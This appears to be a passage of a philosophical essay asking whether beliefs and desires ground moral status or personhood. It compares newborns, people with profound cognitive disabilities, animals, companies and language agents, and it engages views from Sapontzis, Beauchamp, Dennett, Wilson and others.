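Most people think newborns have full moral status, but newborns show far fewer signs of reasoning than many animals do. Sapontzis (1981), in *A Critique of Personhood*, observes that a normal adult dog behaves more intelligently than a human infant. If having beliefs and desires made a being a person, the dog would be a person, but the infant might not be.

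Philosophers also discuss people with profound cognitive disabilities, sometimes comparing them with animals, a comparison that some critics find offensive and unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* considers human beings who, from birth or early life, lack abilities such as self-consciousness or practical reason. Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that any such people exist, and tests can easily miss how much someone who doesn't speak understands. Jeff McMahan thinks some very likely do exist, because a brain can stop developing at any stage.

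The attitude criterion handles people who can't reflect on their own thoughts better than most of its rivals do. A woman who recognizes her sister and reaches for a favorite blanket still has beliefs and desires. The criterion would leave out only people with almost no thought, such as infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain.

The criterion would completely exclude the animal imagined earlier, which feels pain but has no beliefs or desires. Beauchamp (1999) holds in *The Failure of Theories of Personhood* that a creature can have moral standing without any cognitive capacity, because the ability to suffer is enough.

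The simplest response is that the animal and the newborn have moral status because they feel. The criterion allows this, since it doesn't make beliefs and desires necessary. But almost every animal with beliefs and desires presumably feels too, and would have moral status on that basis anyway. The criterion would make a difference only for beings that think without feeling, such as companies and perhaps some AI systems, and it is least convincing in those cases.

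This response also doesn't explain why a newborn should have the *fullest* status. If feeling were enough for that, the animal that only feels pain would be a person. Philosophers have proposed several other explanations:

- **Potential.** A newborn will normally grow into someone who can reason. But this faces Laitinen's point that a prince does not yet have the rights of a king, and some people with profound disabilities may never have had the potential. Matthew Liao proposes that it is enough to have the genetic basis for moral agency, which covers more people but also almost all human embryos.
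- **What could have been.** Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Surovell suggest that people with profound disabilities have full status because they could have had typical abilities, whereas a rat could not. David DeGrazia asks why bad luck should give anyone moral status.
- **Species membership.** Thomas Scanlon includes every being of a kind that is *normally* capable of certain attitudes that respond to reasons. McMahan objects that facts about what some individuals are like can't determine how we should treat others who are different. Scanlon also suggests that being born to a human gives other humans a reason to treat someone as an equal. But that would give no reason to a visiting Martian, who might then do nothing wrong by ignoring a baby's claims.
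- **The benefit of the doubt.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests presuming that every human being has full status, because denying it by mistake would be terrible. Treating people as able to respond can also help them learn to respond. But this would matter less if we had perfect tests, and it may not cover infants with anencephaly.

The presumption seems the best guide for doctors and carers, who can't be sure what a patient understands. It doesn't explain why the patient matters, though, and neither it nor the other explanations attribute this to the patient's own beliefs and desires.

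### Eight beings compared

The table compares eight beings on three features. "Disputed" means that informed people disagree about whether the being has the feature at all.

| Being | Inference-supporting states | Higher-order attitudes | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potted ivy | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Chess program | Yes, about chess | Disputed | Very unlikely |
| Rat | Probably | No clear evidence | Yes, on most views |
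| Crow | Yes | Disputed | Yes, on most views |
| Newborn | Disputed | No clear evidence | Yes |
| Adult with severe aphasia | Yes | Yes, in at least one case | Yes |
| Company | Disputed | Disputed | No, on most views |
| Language agent | Yes, mostly learned from language | Disputed | Disputed |

The newborn and the company are the most instructive cases because they are almost opposites. If French was right, a company such as the bakery reasons about rent and staffing. It may even have attitudes about attitudes, such as a view about what its customers want. The newborn does little or none of this, but it can be in pain. Almost everyone thinks it is worse to hurt a newborn than to break up a company, so their judgment follows the capacity for pain rather than the possession of beliefs and desires.

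But the last column doesn't explain why a newborn should have stronger protection than a rat, which also feels pain and may reason better. Anyone who ranks the newborn above both the company and the rat must either appeal to something that isn't in the table, such as potential or a tie of birth, or stop ranking the newborn above the rat.

### Where a threshold could go

Inference comes in degrees, but people usually think of personhood as all or nothing. Rawls used the example of a circle to explain how everyone above a threshold can be equal. A point near the edge is inside the circle just as much as a point at the center.

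Beauchamp explains that a high threshold for cognitive ability excludes many human beings, while a low one admits some other animals. He considers a primate in a language laboratory that outperforms a patient with worsening Alzheimer's disease. If personhood depended only on cognitive ability, the primate would be more of a person than the patient.

A threshold wouldn't be arbitrary if an important new ability appeared there, and gradual improvement in reasoning might produce one. For instance, an animal that learns more and more signs of food might become able to ask whether a sign is reliable. But a defender of the personhood version can't put the threshold there, because the criterion would then require more than beliefs and desires. Putting it where inference begins would make rats persons, and chess programs too if they have desires. The improved thermostat also suggests that inference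 may have no sharp beginning.

People could also agree on a threshold for personhood, as they do with the voting age, which makes sense even though no one's judgment suddenly changes on a birthday. But someone a day too young to vote only has to wait until the next election, whereas a being just below the threshold for personhood might lose its life. An agreement also couldn't explain why the beings above the threshold mattered more before anyone set it.

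Another option is to let status come in degrees. *What is Phenomenological Bioethics?* describes a view of this kind, held by the philosopher Fredrik Svenaeus, on which infants are early persons and people with dementia are late ones. The paper objects that this still leaves out human beings who never become persons. And if status kept rising with ability, clever adults would matter more than other adults. Mary Anne Warren avoids this by giving all moral agents the same full status, but then she needs a threshold for moral agency.

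The problem of degree is mainly a reason to reject the personhood version of the criterion. It is not a serious problem for the status version. A rabbit with a few simple desires could have a few weak claims on us, and an ape with many desires could have more and stronger ones. We might be unsure whether a snail wants anything, but if its claims would be very weak anyway, the answer matters little.

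### From facts about minds to moral claims

The remaining objections are about whether facts about a being's mind could ever settle how we should treat it. Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, criticizes Dennett for making personhood depend on how it is useful to view something. Wilson argues that Dennett's conditions exclude infants, some people with mental illness and people in comas, even though we owe a dying patient in a coma a dignified death and must keep our promises to her. He also thinks Dennett would have to count a good enough chess machine as a person if the best way to beat it were to suppose it was trying to mislead us.

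Wilson's main complaint is that, on Dennett's account, your status changes with my goals. If I want your kidneys for my sick father, I can treat you as a physical object, and then I have no reason to think of you as a person. Wilson also imagines a computer so sophisticated that I can understand it only by ascribing beliefs to it, while it can predict everything I do from my design. Dennett's account would then require me to grant the computer rights but allow it to deny me mine.

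The best reply is that your status depends on whether the intentional stance would work on you, not on whether anyone takes it. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. Unless they see that she is ordering shares, they won't realize that many other movements would have placed the same order. They would be missing a real pattern, and I would be ignoring the same kind of pattern in you if I took your kidneys. So your status doesn't depend on my goals. The reply doesn't help with infants and people in comas, though.

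A defender of the attitude criterion can avoid the problem about goals more easily, because what a crow's brain represents doesn't depend on what anyone wants from the crow. But a different gap remains. Sapontzis separates the descriptive concept of a person, which he thinks covers just human beings in everyday use, from the moral one. He considers three ways to show that the two concepts apply to the same beings, and rejects them all:

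1. It might follow from the meanings of words or from logic. But then we could deduce that we must respect someone's life from the bare fact that she is human, and he thinks no such deduction works.
2. It might be part of human nature to see things this way. But slave owners denied moral status to many human beings, and some religious traditions grant it to animals.
3. Morality might be impossible without rational beings, who would therefore deserve respect. But infants aren't rational, and Sapontzis thinks that many animals show virtues such as courage and devotion without having human intelligence.

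He concludes that moral status should depend on virtue. On this view, a guide dog deserves respect and a man who robs a blind person deserves contempt.

The same gap separates "The crow wants the nut" from "We have a reason not to take the nut", but defenders of the attitude criterion needn't claim that the second statement follows from the first alone, because the criterion is itself a moral principle. Sapontzis relies on a moral principle too, since a dog's loyalty depends on how it behaves and why, and these are facts about the dog. Two beings alike in every other way couldn't differ in moral status, so some facts about them must matter. And because newborns have no virtues yet, Sapontzis has to base their rights on the moral character they will develop, which brings back the problems with potential.

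Beauchamp argues that no set of cognitive properties gives a being moral standing by itself, since a computer, a dangerous predator or an evil demon could be rational, self-conscious and able to act on purpose. He argues that we also need a separate principle, such as respect for persons, and that we would have to defend this principle on its own.

This is true, but it is equally true of pain. A rat's suffering gives us a reason to help only if suffering is bad, as Beauchamp recognizes when he appeals to the principle that we should avoid causing it. His real advantage is that hardly anyone doubts this principle, whereas the cases of the company and Quinn's radio man cast doubt on the principle that satisfying desires is always good for whoever has them. But Beauchamp also says that animals have interests in moving freely and staying alive, apart from their interest in avoiding pain. This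 fits the earlier case of the crow in a comfortable cage.

Beauchamp recommends that we stop using the concept of a person to settle moral questions and ask directly which properties matter and why. Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *The End of Personhood*, gives bioethicists the same advice and suggests they talk about interests, sentience and respect instead. Matthews (2024), in *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics*, thinks the case for ending talk of personhood applies mostly in private settings. Kramer, in *Prospects for Engineering Personhood*, proposes that we also ask what we want the concept to be, since we might be able to improve it.

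Sapontzis gives a moral reason for dropping the concept of a person. He thinks the concept protects those who count as persons partly by permitting people to do as they please with everything else, as when they kill millions of unwanted dogs and cats because caring for them would cost too much. If we started to count crows as persons and changed nothing else, crows would be much safer, but people would feel as free as before to harm any animal that fell slightly short of the criterion.
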